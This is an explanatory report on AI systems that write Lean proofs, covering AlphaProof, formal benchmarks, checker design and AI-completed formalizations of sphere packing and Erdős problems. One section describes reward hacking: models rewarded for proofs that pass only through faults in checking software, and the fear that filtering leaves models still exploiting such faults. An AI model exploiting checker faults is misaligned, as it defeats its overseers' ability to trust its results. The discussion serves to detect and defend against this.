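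The loop can tolerate only so many bad translations. If most of the translated problems were trivial, the model would learn little from them. Some translation mistakes make a problem's assumptions contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. A model trained on many such problems might learn to look for contradictory assumptions first, which would be a valid way to prove them but wouldn't help with real problems.

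Even one wrong translation matters in a test, because people read the score as the number of original problems the system can solve. A mistranslation can make a hard problem trivial or an easy one impossible. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites an audit by Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh that found systematic differences between the prose and Lean versions of problems in miniF2F, a widely used test set.

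In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran language models on a public collection of formalized conjectures. Their system produced a short, valid disproof of the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians have known the conjecture to be true for two decades, but the Lean version had left out a hypothesis. The disproof would have been a perfectly good training example, and it helped the researchers find the mistake in the statement, but it was worthless as a claim about the conjecture itself.

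### Practising on variants of one problem

As in the earlier factoring example, a pass-or-fail reward is no use on a problem the model never solves. To get around this on the hardest problems, Hubert and colleagues used a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates millions of variants of the problem and trains on them, using the same loop as before.

The α problem shows why this can work. Suppose the variants include these three:

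- Every even whole number has the property. If α = 2k, the sum is k × n × (n + 1), which is a multiple of n.
- No odd whole number has it. With n = 2, the sum is α + 2α = 3α, which is odd.
- No number between 0 and 1 has it. The terms are all 0 until the first n for which nα reaches 1, and that term is 1. The sum is then 1, which is not a multiple of n because n is at least 2.

Each of the three variants is much easier than the full problem, but together they cover most of it. Any real number is an even integer plus a remainder greater than −1 and at most 1. The even part adds a multiple of n to the sum, so only the remainder matters. The variants cover remainders of 0, 1 and everything between 0 and 1, which leaves only those between −1 and 0.

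These variants are invented examples, and AlphaProof's own may not divide a problem so neatly. But proving easier variants gives the model successes to learn from and makes it more likely to find useful steps in its next attempt. The variants can also contain mistakes, for the same reason that translations can. The model may be able to disprove a false variant, but an irrelevant one wastes some computing time.

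During the olympiad, the system kept generating and training on variants of a problem until it found a full solution. This takes a lot of compute, since the training serves only that problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* reports that developers also used the method in an extension of Kimina-Prover, another model that writes Lean proofs.

### The 2024 olympiad result

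AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. One of these was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the four solutions and gave each the full 7 points, for a total of 28 out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold.

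People translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof, even though the team had a model that could translate, so the result doesn't show that AlphaProof could take a prose exam unaided. It also had more time than the contestants, who work in two sessions of four and a half hours. The systems solved one problem within minutes and needed up to three days for the others. Kevin Buzzard congratulated the team in Wieser's discussion but remarked that the students would have solved far more problems if they'd had three days.

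AlphaGeometry 2 contributed a quarter of the points without using Lean. It combines a language model with a program that derives geometric facts by fixed rules. It solved its problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal version, helped by a point it added to the diagram. The system could already solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years.

AlphaProof's three problems all asked for an answer as well as a proof, and the Lean statements did not contain the answers. Buzzard called this the "hard mode" version. According to a passage from the Nature paper, quoted by a reader in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model that could also run Python code, for hundreds of candidate answers. The correct answer was among them for every problem that needed one. Lean therefore certified proofs of answers that Gemini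 had guessed outside Lean.

Lean can't check whether an answer is satisfactory either. In the statement above, someone could fill the blank with a copy of the set on the left, and Lean would accept `rfl` as the proof. The resulting statement is true, but it only says that the numbers with this property are the numbers with this property, so the answer would get no points at an olympiad.

The proofs look strange to mathematicians. Floris van Doorn, who read them on the day of the announcement, found that the solution to the second problem begins with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as `(10)+2`. The whole argument is in the first case, and the other is treated as trivial. The induction is unnecessary but valid, so Lean accepts it, and a pass-or-fail reward doesn't penalize a model for including it. Lean experts on the team had to add comments so that people could follow the arguments.

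Buzzard did not expect the method to carry over to research, because olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer in the same discussion, thought it would be useful sooner. A mathematician who suspects that a small intermediate claim is true could ask the system to prove it, and a proof would be valuable even if nobody could understand it. The Nature paper notes limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia (2025).

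### Formal provers in 2025 and 2026

Provers improved quickly after AlphaProof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in Lean, and that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Seed-Prover's developers trained it to use Lean as a tool, while Numina-Lean-Agent is a general coding agent with added Lean tools.

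By October 2026, general language models were matching or beating systems built to prove theorems. Moalla and colleagues at Meta put such models in a simple loop called h1. The model edits a Lean file, receives Lean's errors after every edit, and can search Mathlib or test a fragment of a proof. When it submits the file, a separate program checks the result. If the check fails, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues. The loop includes no instructions for breaking up the problem.

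| Test | Another system | General model in h1 |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench, 672 past competition problems | 672 (Aleph Prover) | 670 in one run each, 672 with retries (GPT-5.5) |
| 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, 6 problems | 6 (AxiomProver) | 6 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FATE-X, 100 problems in doctoral-level algebra | 34 (Leanstral 1.5) | 90 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| FormalQualBench, 23 doctoral-level theorems | 10 (MerLean) | 14 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
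| 100 research conjectures with known solutions | 50 (AlphaProof), 66 (a later DeepMind agent) | 78 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The olympiad problems cost about $8 each in model usage. On the research conjectures, DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive open model, matched AlphaProof's 50 solutions with an estimated spending limit of less than $0.30 per problem. Among the accepted attempts, the longest proof was 7,124 lines and the longest run lasted 95 hours.

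Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that some of these scores could reflect solutions the models had seen in training. This is less of a worry for the 2026 olympiad, since GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the contest. Comparing scores from different companies also requires care, because a problem's difficulty depends on its formal statement. When the company Harmonic presented its Lean proofs for the 2025 olympiad, Myers asked in *Harmonic*, a discussion started by Meiburg (2025), whether its system had received the answers along with the problems. Shortly before, Myers had published Lean versions of the problems in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025) and argued that all companies should use a common set. Google DeepMind has since released its own collection of past problems as *The formal-imo benchmark*.

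### Rewarding a fault in the checker

All of this assumes that the software accepts only valid proofs. Besides the kernel, a training system needs software to run Lean, read its output and decide whether the attempt succeeded. A fault in any of these parts can cause the system to reward a failed proof.

In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, GasStationManager (2025) argued that a long enough training run will find such faults. Suppose a system makes 32 attempts at each of 80 million statements, or about 2.6 billion attempts in all. A fault that only one attempt in 100 million would trigger by chance would appear about 26 times. Each update would then reinforce it, as happened with the arithmetic grader that accepted any answer containing "python".

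Some of the Lean proofs reported for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model released in 2025, passed only because of a fault in the checking software.

GasStationManager suggested planting statements known to be false among the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the developers know the checker has a fault. They could also include a statement and its negation and see whether both pass. A system like AlphaProof, which already looks for both proofs and disproofs, could make this comparison for every statement it settles.

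Planted statements may miss some faults. Jason Rute, another participant, pointed out that a language model might not try to prove something obviously false, but might exploit the same fault to prove a statement that looks plausible. GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard each version of a model that exploits a fault to prove a planted statement, they may end up with a version that avoids those statements but still exploits the fault elsewhere.

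Another suggestion was to have a second model read the proofs without Lean. GasStationManager tried this with o3 and Claude Opus 4, two of the leading models at the time. Both found the bad step in a proof that a faulty check had accepted, but both rejected a valid proof that had some compressed, hard-to-read steps. They did better on other proofs, and when asked to check the valid proof's main claims one at a time, they confirmed that its outline was sound. A second model could therefore help developers decide which proofs to investigate, but it is too unreliable to replace Lean.

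Rute thought the community could mostly prevent the problem by relying on a small amount of heavily inspected code. He proposed a fast check during training, a stricter one at regular intervals, and the strict check for every published result. GasStationManager agreed that this was necessary but pointed out that some users also need to trust Lean's compiler. If the model finds a fault that the strict check also misses, the training system will reward the model and nobody will be warned. Planted false statements are useful mainly against that case.

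### SafeVerify: comparing the theorem with the request

GasStationManager had already written a stricter checker, called *SafeVerify*. It does a similar job to the comparator tool described earlier. The user supplies one file with the requested theorem, leaving `sorry` in place of the proof, and a second file with the finished work. The program then makes three main checks:

1. It runs the contents of both files through the kernel again, without relying on the earlier run.
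2. For every theorem in the first file, it looks for one in the second with the same name and exactly the same statement. Definitions also have to match, unless the first file left them for the solver to complete.
3. It lists the axioms behind every theorem and definition in the second file, and rejects the file if there are any beyond the three standard ones.

Suppose the first file asks for the theorem about even numbers, with the correct definition of `IsEven`.

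| What the second file contains | Result |
|---|---|
| The original proof | Accepted |
| `IsEven` redefined as "three times some number" | Rejected, because the definition has changed |
| A theorem named `even_plus_even` about a + a instead of a + b | Rejected, because the statement has changed |
| A proof that relies on the unfinished lemma `distribute` | Rejected, because it depends on `sorryAx` |

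Lean on its own accepts all four files, though it gives a warning for the last. The comparison works because the person who wants the theorem controls the first file. If that person's definition is wrong, as in the earlier example with multiples of 3, the proof will still pass every check. SafeVerify also doesn't recheck imported libraries unless the user changes the program, and it can't detect a few Lean features, so users have to look for those separately.

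When GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina-Prover's published solutions to miniF2F, all but 11 passed. Those 11 relied on Lean's compiler for a calculation, which adds an extra axiom. They may well be correct, and in one the compiler was only counting the members of a small set. Readers now know which proofs depend on the compiler as well as the kernel, and can decide whether to accept them.

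The operators of the PutnamBench leaderboard have used SafeVerify on some submissions, and h1 uses it for the final check. During a run, h1's model gets quick feedback from Lean's ordinary tools, and SafeVerify examines only the files the model submits. Rute proposed a similar division for training.

### Does training need a formal checker?

In December 2024, Yang and colleagues argued for using formal systems because prose solutions to advanced problems are scarce and models are unreliable at checking their own reasoning. A formal system helps with both problems, because a model can generate its own proofs and use the checker to find out which are valid. At the time, models trained on prose had succeeded mostly at school-level problems with numerical answers, while AlphaProof had just reached the silver-medal standard. The blog post *alphaproof and the imo*, written before the 2025 olympiad,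 predicted that the checker would make AlphaProof easier to scale up.

At the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI's gold-level model used no Lean and no other tools, as Asher (2025) noted in the discussion thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*. A participant in *gdm claims gold medal*, a thread started by Thaman (2025), made the same observation about Google DeepMind's entry. Google DeepMind had already tested a system that wrote its proofs in prose alongside AlphaProof in 2024.

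These results show that a system can reach gold-medal standard without writing its answers in Lean. It is less certain whether formal proofs played any part in the training, because OpenAI and Google disclosed so little about it. DeepSeekMath-V2, which used a model trained to grade prose proofs, is better evidence that prose can be enough for training too.

Formalization also restricts what a model can practise, because AlphaProof's training loop needs problems that a person or a model can state in Lean. In 2024 Buzzard said that the interesting conjectures in his part of number theory could not even be stated in Lean, because nobody had yet formalized the definitions they use. Another participant suggested that combinatorics problems, the only ones AlphaProof failed to solve, are especially hard for people to formalize. A model that trains on prose can work on any problem that people can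 write down, although its reward will be less reliable.

The h1 results weaken the case for training specialized provers. In that loop, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 43 of the FATE-X problems, compared with 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a model built for writing Lean proofs. But general models have probably seen a lot of Lean during training too, and most of their developers don't say how much. Moalla and colleagues can therefore compare the finished systems but can't isolate the effect of training against a checker. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model with the same amount of computing, one against Lean and the other against a prose grader, and test both on new problems in both formats.

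Access to Lean while solving a problem helps with formal proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 of the FATE-X problems in an ordinary coding tool, 73 when it also had h1's instructions and Lean tools, and 83 in the full h1 loop, which made it continue after a failed check. A developer can provide this feedback without having used Lean in training.

Exact rewards probably matter most for long proofs, because a grader reading a long proof in prose has many more chances to miss an error. A laboratory that wants to train models on long proofs therefore has a stronger reason to pay for formalization than one that wants a model to do well at olympiads.

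## Sphere packing: what it costs to convert a proof

Formalizing a long proof used to take a team of specialists many years. Sphere packing, the study of how densely equal balls can fill space, shows how much this has changed. A team formalized the three-dimensional theorem by hand, finishing in 2014 after about 20 work-years. For the eight-dimensional theorem, people did the preparatory work over nearly two years, and an AI agent completed the formalization in five days.

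### The Kepler conjecture and its referees

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a pyramid of stacked cannonballs, in which the balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. As Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, explains, it turns a question about infinitely many balls into a finite list of cases:

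1. Divide space into cells around the balls. This shows that any counterexample would have to contain one ball whose near neighbours crowd it too closely.
2. Record how those neighbours fit together as a graph, a network of points and lines. A computer search lists every graph that a counterexample could produce.
3. For each graph, write down the inequalities that the distances and angles would have to satisfy, and show that nothing satisfies them all.

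The third step relies on a simplification, which *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) illustrates with a small example. Suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If we replace x² with a new variable y and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4, then x + y ≥ 6, which contradicts x + y ≤ 3. The new inequalities involve no squares or angles, so a computer can handle thousands of such systems with linear programming, a standard method. A separate program proved the geometric inequalities that the rest of the argument depends on.

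Twelve referees worked on the proof for years and, according to Hales, quit from exhaustion. They had checked many assertions, found them essentially correct every time, and were strongly convinced that the approach was sound. But they couldn't reliably check every step, and the full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification. The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* issued a policy that reviewers might not check computer calculations line by line, and would instead examine how the authors had guarded against errors. Spot checks like the referees' are good evidence that errors are rare, but they can't rule out an error in the parts nobody read. In *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, Barendregt and Wiedijk sorted famous theorems by who could verify them, and put Fermat's Last Theorem under "specialist" and Kepler's conjecture under "computer".

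### Flyspeck

Hales grew frustrated with the delay and in January 2003 announced a project to formalize the proof, so that nobody would have to rely on referees. He called it Flyspeck, a word containing the letters F, P and K, for "formal proof of Kepler". Groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi did most of the work in HOL Light and Isabelle, two proof assistants older than Lean. They finished on 10 August 2014, according to *Formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, the published official account, which has 22 authors. The project produced about half a million lines of code.

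The formal statement is short. Take balls of radius 1, so that any two centres are at least 2 apart. The theorem is that for every such packing there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number N of centres within distance r of the origin satisfies

N ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

The N balls have a total volume of N × 4π/3, and a container of radius r has a volume of 4πr³/3, so the density is N/r³, which is at most π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for effects at the edge of the container and approaches zero as the container grows. The team chose this form so that readers wouldn't have to check a formal definition of volume.

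A laptop can check the main part of the proof in about five hours. Checking the geometric inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours, because HOL Light proves each arithmetic step as a theorem instead of using the processor's result directly.

Most of the human work went into rewriting the mathematics. Almost every week, Hales found that improving the prose proof would help more than formalizing it as it stood. At one point the revised text reached nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would grow to 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal published a better way of dividing space into cells, which made the text much shorter but the computer calculations longer. The final version has 300 pages of text and three computer programs.

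The rewriting and formalization exposed hundreds of small errors. The most serious was in the hardest estimate of the original text, and the team corrected it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). They also found a bug in the program that listed the graphs. The bug had not affected the 1998 proof, but it had made an early draft of the new one miss two graphs. Since the formal proof follows the rewritten version, Hales and colleagues do not claim that the original proof is free of errors.

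One part of Flyspeck still depends on careful reading. The team proved in Isabelle that the list of graphs is complete but did everything else in HOL Light, and no available tool could transfer the result between the two systems. Someone therefore translated the statement by hand, and the HOL Light proof takes it as an assumption. If the translation were wrong, each part could pass its own system's checks without the two together proving Kepler's conjecture. Hales calls this the weakest link in the project, though the translator only had to copy definitions accurately.

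### Dimensions 8 and 24

A point in eight-dimensional space is a list of eight numbers, and a ball is the set of points within some distance of its centre. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that the densest packing in this space places the centres on the E8 lattice. Its points are those whose coordinates are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers, and add up to an even number. The closest two points are √2 apart, so the balls have radius √2/2. An eight-dimensional ball of radius r has volume π⁴r⁸/24, and the lattice has one point per unit of volume, so the density is

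π⁴/24 × (√2/2)⁸ = π⁴/384

which is about 25%.

Proving that nothing is denser required a different kind of argument from Hales's. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had found a way to obtain an upper limit from a single function f. The function must be smooth, fade away quickly and be zero or negative at every point at least 1 from the origin. Its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves, must never be negative. If f meets these conditions and isn't zero everywhere, no packing has a density greater than

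f(0)/f̂(0) × the volume of a ball of radius 1/2

In dimension 8 that ball has volume π⁴/6144, so a function with a ratio of 16 gives a limit of exactly π⁴/384. Viazovska constructed such a "magic" function from modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions of a complex variable. Within days, she and four colleagues used similar methods to solve the problem in dimension 24. She received the Fields Medal in 2022.

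### How a blueprint works

In November 2023 Sidharth Hariharan, an undergraduate on exchange at the Swiss university EPFL, met Viazovska after a talk by Kevin Buzzard. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, Hariharan and Viazovska began formalizing her proof in Lean the following year so that he could learn the mathematics from her. Viazovska wrote the first version of the blueprint, a detailed prose proof that divides the argument into definitions and lemmas small enough to formalize one at a time. A dependency graph shows which lemmas rely on which others.

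A project like this can begin by stating its goal in Lean and leaving the proof blank:

```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density := sorry
```

The left side is the highest density that packings in dimension 8 can approach, and the right side is the density of the E8 packing. Contributors then have to supply every definition that Mathlib lacks. In this project, a sphere packing is a set of centres, a positive distance called the separation, and a proof that any two centres are at least that far apart. Each ball's radius is half the separation. Further definitions specify the density, the E8 lattice and several of the modular forms.

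Each lemma in the blueprint becomes a Lean statement ending in the placeholder `sorry`, which volunteers replace with a proof. They can work in any order because a proof may cite a lemma that no one has proved yet. The main theorem is finished when no `sorry` remains in its proof or in any lemma it depends on.

Contributors also have to make choices that a prose proof can leave open. Viazovska's function contains integrals along paths in the complex plane, and the prose definition gives only the endpoints because every suitable path gives the same value. A Lean definition needs a particular path. The team chose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments because Mathlib already had the necessary theorem for rectangles (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*). A later step needed a region of another shape that touched the real line,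 where Lean had no definition of the functions involved. The team had not yet formalized that step when the paper was written. For the two inequalities that complete the proof, they replaced Viazovska's argument with a more algebraic one by team member Seewoo Lee.

### What Gauss added

In late 2025 a start-up called Math, Inc. told the team that its AI agent, Gauss, had filled 30 of the project's `sorry` placeholders. The company contributed some of these proofs and then stopped communicating. On 30 January 2026 its chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan and told him that Gauss had finished the proof for dimension 8.

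| Part of the work | Written by people beforehand | Completed by Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and main statement | Packings, density, the E8 packing, the magic function, the theorem itself | 161 mostly small auxiliary definitions |
| Modular forms | The main functions and many identities between them | A general theorem that the team wanted but the main result didn't need |
| Magic function | The chosen paths and the rectangle argument | The proof that its two components have the required Fourier transforms |

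The figure of 161 comes from a list compiled by an AI coding tool. Chris Birkbeck, one of the project's leaders, requested the list and looked it over briefly. The Lean code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days, and a clean-up then reduced it to 60,000.

Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. answered questions about the run in *Discussion for Autoformalization*, a thread that Hariharan (2026) started. People had asked Gauss to move the project to a newer version of Lean, reorganize the files and fix a tool for calculating with complex numbers. They had given it no mathematical hints and had left the blueprint unchanged. Poiroux merged the result with the latest version of the project. He declined to release the intermediate history, so outsiders can inspect the finished code but not how Gauss produced it.

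The maintainers could decide whether to believe the result without reading all the new code. They confirmed that Gauss hadn't changed their definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked for tricks that might change how Lean interprets the file, and ran a separate checking program. These checks were possible because people had written the statement and its definitions before Gauss began.

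The checks don't establish that Gauss followed Viazovska's argument, or even the blueprint's. Hariharan and colleagues were still investigating whether it did in the spring of 2026. As with the Navier–Stokes proof, Lean's acceptance shows that the theorem is true but doesn't show that any particular prose proof of it is correct.

Gauss had no blueprint for dimension 24. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) reports that Gauss formalized the published paper in two weeks, looking up other literature when necessary. In Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work*, Poiroux put the result at around 120,000 lines. The two dimensions together come to about 200,000. The lack of a blueprint makes this stronger evidence that Gauss can work from an ordinary paper, but the proof builds on the dimension 8 result, for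 which people had already worked out the definitions and much of the theory.

### The price of a page

Freek Wiedijk tried to put a price on formalization around 2000. In *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker*, Wiedijk starts from the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal text divided by the length of the informal text it came from. It was close to 4 in every case he had measured. A textbook page holds about 3 kilobytes, so its formal version would take up about 12. Two earlier projects suggested that a megabyte of formal text takes about 2.5 person-years. The cost per page is therefore

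12/1024 × 2.5 ≈ 0.03 person-years

or about a week and a half. At that rate a 400-page textbook would take 12 person-years, and a library covering the undergraduate curriculum would take 140.

Flyspeck took more work. Its 20 work-years for 300 pages come to about three and a half weeks per page, but this includes formalizing the computer calculations. Wiedijk warned that a few lines could take a lot of work to formalize when they cite something missing from the library. For example, a textbook may cover the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop divides the plane into an inside and an outside, in a few lines. Users of the proof assistant Mizar had already spent about four person-years on it and were not finished.

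Viazovska's paper is about 25 pages long, so the 60,000 lines of Lean for dimension 8 amount to 2,400 per page. If a printed page has 40 lines, that is 60 lines of Lean for each line of the paper. The same calculation for Flyspeck gives a ratio of about 40. Neither figure is directly comparable with Wiedijk's factor of 4, which is a ratio of file sizes and comes from other kinds of text, and much of the Lean code develops background theory that Viazovska could take for granted. But the figures give no sign that formal proofs are getting shorter, and the reduction in work has come from people having to write less of the proofs themselves.

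| Formalization | Time | Resulting code |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 3, by people | About 20 work-years | About 500,000 lines |
| Dimension 8, by people | Nearly two calendar years | About 20,000 lines, unfinished |
| Dimension 8, completed by Gauss | 5 days | 60,000 lines in total |
| Dimension 24, by Gauss | 2 weeks | About 120,000 lines |

According to Math, Inc., the team had expected to need another six months for dimension 8, so Gauss, which took five days, finished about 35 times sooner. The five days leave out the groundwork and the later editing. It is harder to say how much cheaper this was. Someone in the discussion thread asked how long the run had taken and how many parts of the task Gauss had worked on at once, and Poiroux answered only the first question. The company's announcement doesn't give the computing cost either. A fairer comparison may become possible if an AI system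 formalizes the Kepler conjecture in Lean. Morrison proposed this as a test problem in *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*.

### Bulk, reuse and credit

Nobody seriously doubted Viazovska's theorem, so a certificate that it is true was of little use. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral supervisor, calls the formalization "close to worthless" on its own. He explains that the participants wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work. A formal proof that is correct but unpleasant to read or reuse does little for either aim.

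The team found much to clean up. Gauss sometimes wrote proofs hundreds of lines long, which are slow to compile and hard to maintain, and sometimes proved trivial facts such as 4 = 2 + 2. It repeated patterns where a person would have written one reusable lemma, and it proved special cases of theorems already in Mathlib. Birkbeck found that one of its definitions was a less general version of one in the library. Most of its new definitions lacked the basic lemmas that make a definition convenient to use.

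In reply, Math, Inc. points out that Gauss can tidy its own code and had already cut the two proofs from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. But Hariharan and colleagues found that cutting the dimension 8 proof from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating it, and the shorter version still didn't meet the project's standards. Human projects can have the same fault. Hales admits that Flyspeck's contributors mostly proved lemmas only in the form they needed, and that the code would need more work before others could easily use it.

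The dispute over credit was more personal. Hariharan's team, mostly early-career researchers, had welcomed contributions from AI companies and had set aside part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis. They did not expect a company to finish everything in secret. Avigad quotes a colleague who calls this "drive-by proving". The team worried that an announcement would credit AI alone for a project they had spent almost two years planning, and that nobody would have a reason to improve the code after the company declared the project complete.

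Poiroux told Scientific American that Math, Inc. had been too small to improve Gauss and work with the team at the same time, and that in its excitement it hadn't fully considered the consequences. The company agreed to a joint announcement, credited the team's blueprint and code, and promised to help revise what Gauss had written. Avigad thinks it is too early to tell how well this will work. Three days after the February announcement, the main theorem's proof in the project's own code was still `sorry`, because the maintainers were keeping Gauss's work separate until they could edit it.

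## Erdős problems: when the formal statement is not the intended one

The sphere packing team could accept Gauss's proof without reading it all because they had written the theorem and its definitions themselves. But many open problems are stated only in prose, and someone has to translate them into Lean before a prover can start. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original.

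Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom launched a website to catalogue them in 2023, according to Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026). Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős sometimes stated a problem unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version. Many of the problems are also in formal-conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. A problem's meaning can therefore change twice, first when it is written up for the website and again when that wording is translated into Lean.

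### Problem 124: two versions of one question

Erdős Problem 124 is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of given bases, using each power of each base at most once. For the bases 3, 4 and 7, the available powers are 1, 3, 9 and so on, then 1, 4, 16 and so on, then 1, 7, 49 and so on. The problem covers any finite set of bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

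Slightly simplified, the Lean version in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* is:

```lean
∀ D : Finset ℕ, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) → 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, (d - 1)⁻¹ →
  ∀ᶠ n in atTop, n ∈ ∑ d ∈ D, sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0
```

Here `D` is the finite set of bases, and `∀ᶠ n in atTop` means "for every sufficiently large n". `sumsOfDistinctPowers d 0` is the set of all sums of distinct powers of d, where the smallest power allowed is d⁰ = 1.

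In late November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave the problem to the company's prover, Aristotle, which produced a Lean proof within hours. Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev said of the result, "Mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*.

The statement has a very short proof. List all the powers in increasing order and let x be the next one on the list. For each base d, let dᵐ be the first power not yet used, so dᵐ is at least x. The earlier powers of d add up to

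1 + d + … + dᵐ⁻¹ = (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1)

Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the earlier powers of all the bases have a sum S of at least x − 1. If adding some of these powers together can give every whole number from 0 to S, then including x, which is at most S + 1, extends the range to S + x without a gap. Repeating this step covers every whole number, by a known result called Brown's criterion.

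In 1996 Erdős asked a harder version in a paper with Burr, Graham and Li. It excludes the smallest powers, so with bases 3, 4 and 7 the available numbers might be 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, without any 1s. In Lean, the `0` at the end becomes a number `k` that can't be zero. The harder version also requires that no whole number above 1 divides all the bases, since sums of multiples of 3, for example, are multiples of 3. Without the 1s, the sum of the earlier powers may be less than x − 1, so the short proof no longer works.

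The Lean community discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread started by Nguyễn (2025). Within an hour, Kevin Buzzard asked for a literature search and for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom replied the same day that the proof was correct and answered a question Erdős had asked, but that it was the easier version, from two obscure 1997 problem collections. He speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. Terence Tao, whom Mindplex quotes, thought Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and pointed out that nobody had noticed before Aristotle solved the problem.

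Alexeev had correctly described his Lean statement as a faithful version of the one on the website. The problem had changed decades earlier, between the paper and the collections, so comparing the Lean statement with the website would not have revealed the change. Google DeepMind's collection now contains both versions as separate theorems and credits Alexeev and Aristotle only with the easier one.

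### Problem 728: deciding what the question was

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. If a + b is at most n, then a! × b! always divides n!. Problem 728 asks how far a + b can exceed n when n! has some help, in the form of an extra factor:

a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!

For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap a + b − n is 2, and 10! × 2! is exactly 12 times 7! × 5!.

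As first worded, the question had trivial answers. If b = n, both sides equal a! × n!, so the condition holds and the gap is a, which can be as large as you like. Erdős presumably wasn't asking about that. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* therefore requires the gap to lie between two multiples of log n. In slightly shorter notation, the Lean statement is:

```lean
∀ᶠ ε in 𝓝[>] (0 : ℝ), ∀ C C' : ℝ, 0 < C → C < C' →
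  ∃ a b n : ℕ, 0 < n ∧ a > ε * n ∧ b > ε * n ∧
    a ! * b ! ∣ n ! * (a + b - n)! ∧
    n + C * Real.log n < a + b ∧ a + b < n + C' * Real.log n
```

The first line means "for every sufficiently small positive ε, and all C and C′ with 0 < C < C′". Both a and b must be larger than εn. If b = n, then a must also be smaller than C′ log n, which is impossible once n is large because log n grows much more slowly than n.

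The website did not yet have this wording when Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge, announced a proof on 4 January 2026. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts what happened. GPT-5.2 Pro had supplied an informal argument, and Aristotle had turned it into Lean. But the problem on the website was vague, and it wasn't clear whether Barreto's version was the intended one. People on the site's forum discussed what Erdős must have meant and agreed to count the proof as a partial result. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version. It answered yes, and by the next day Aristotle had produced a formal proof.

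For any 0 < C₁ < C₂ and any ε between 0 and 1/2, the new theorem gives infinitely many solutions in which a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n and the gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. The upper limit on b rules out the trivial solutions.

The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, where k is the gap. The condition becomes that the number of ways to choose k things from m + k divides the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. In the example above, m = 5 and k = 2, and 21 divides 252. The number of times a prime p divides the second quantity equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. The proof therefore requires an m that produces many carries for every small prime at once. By a counting argument, such an m exists between M and 2M whenever M is large enough.

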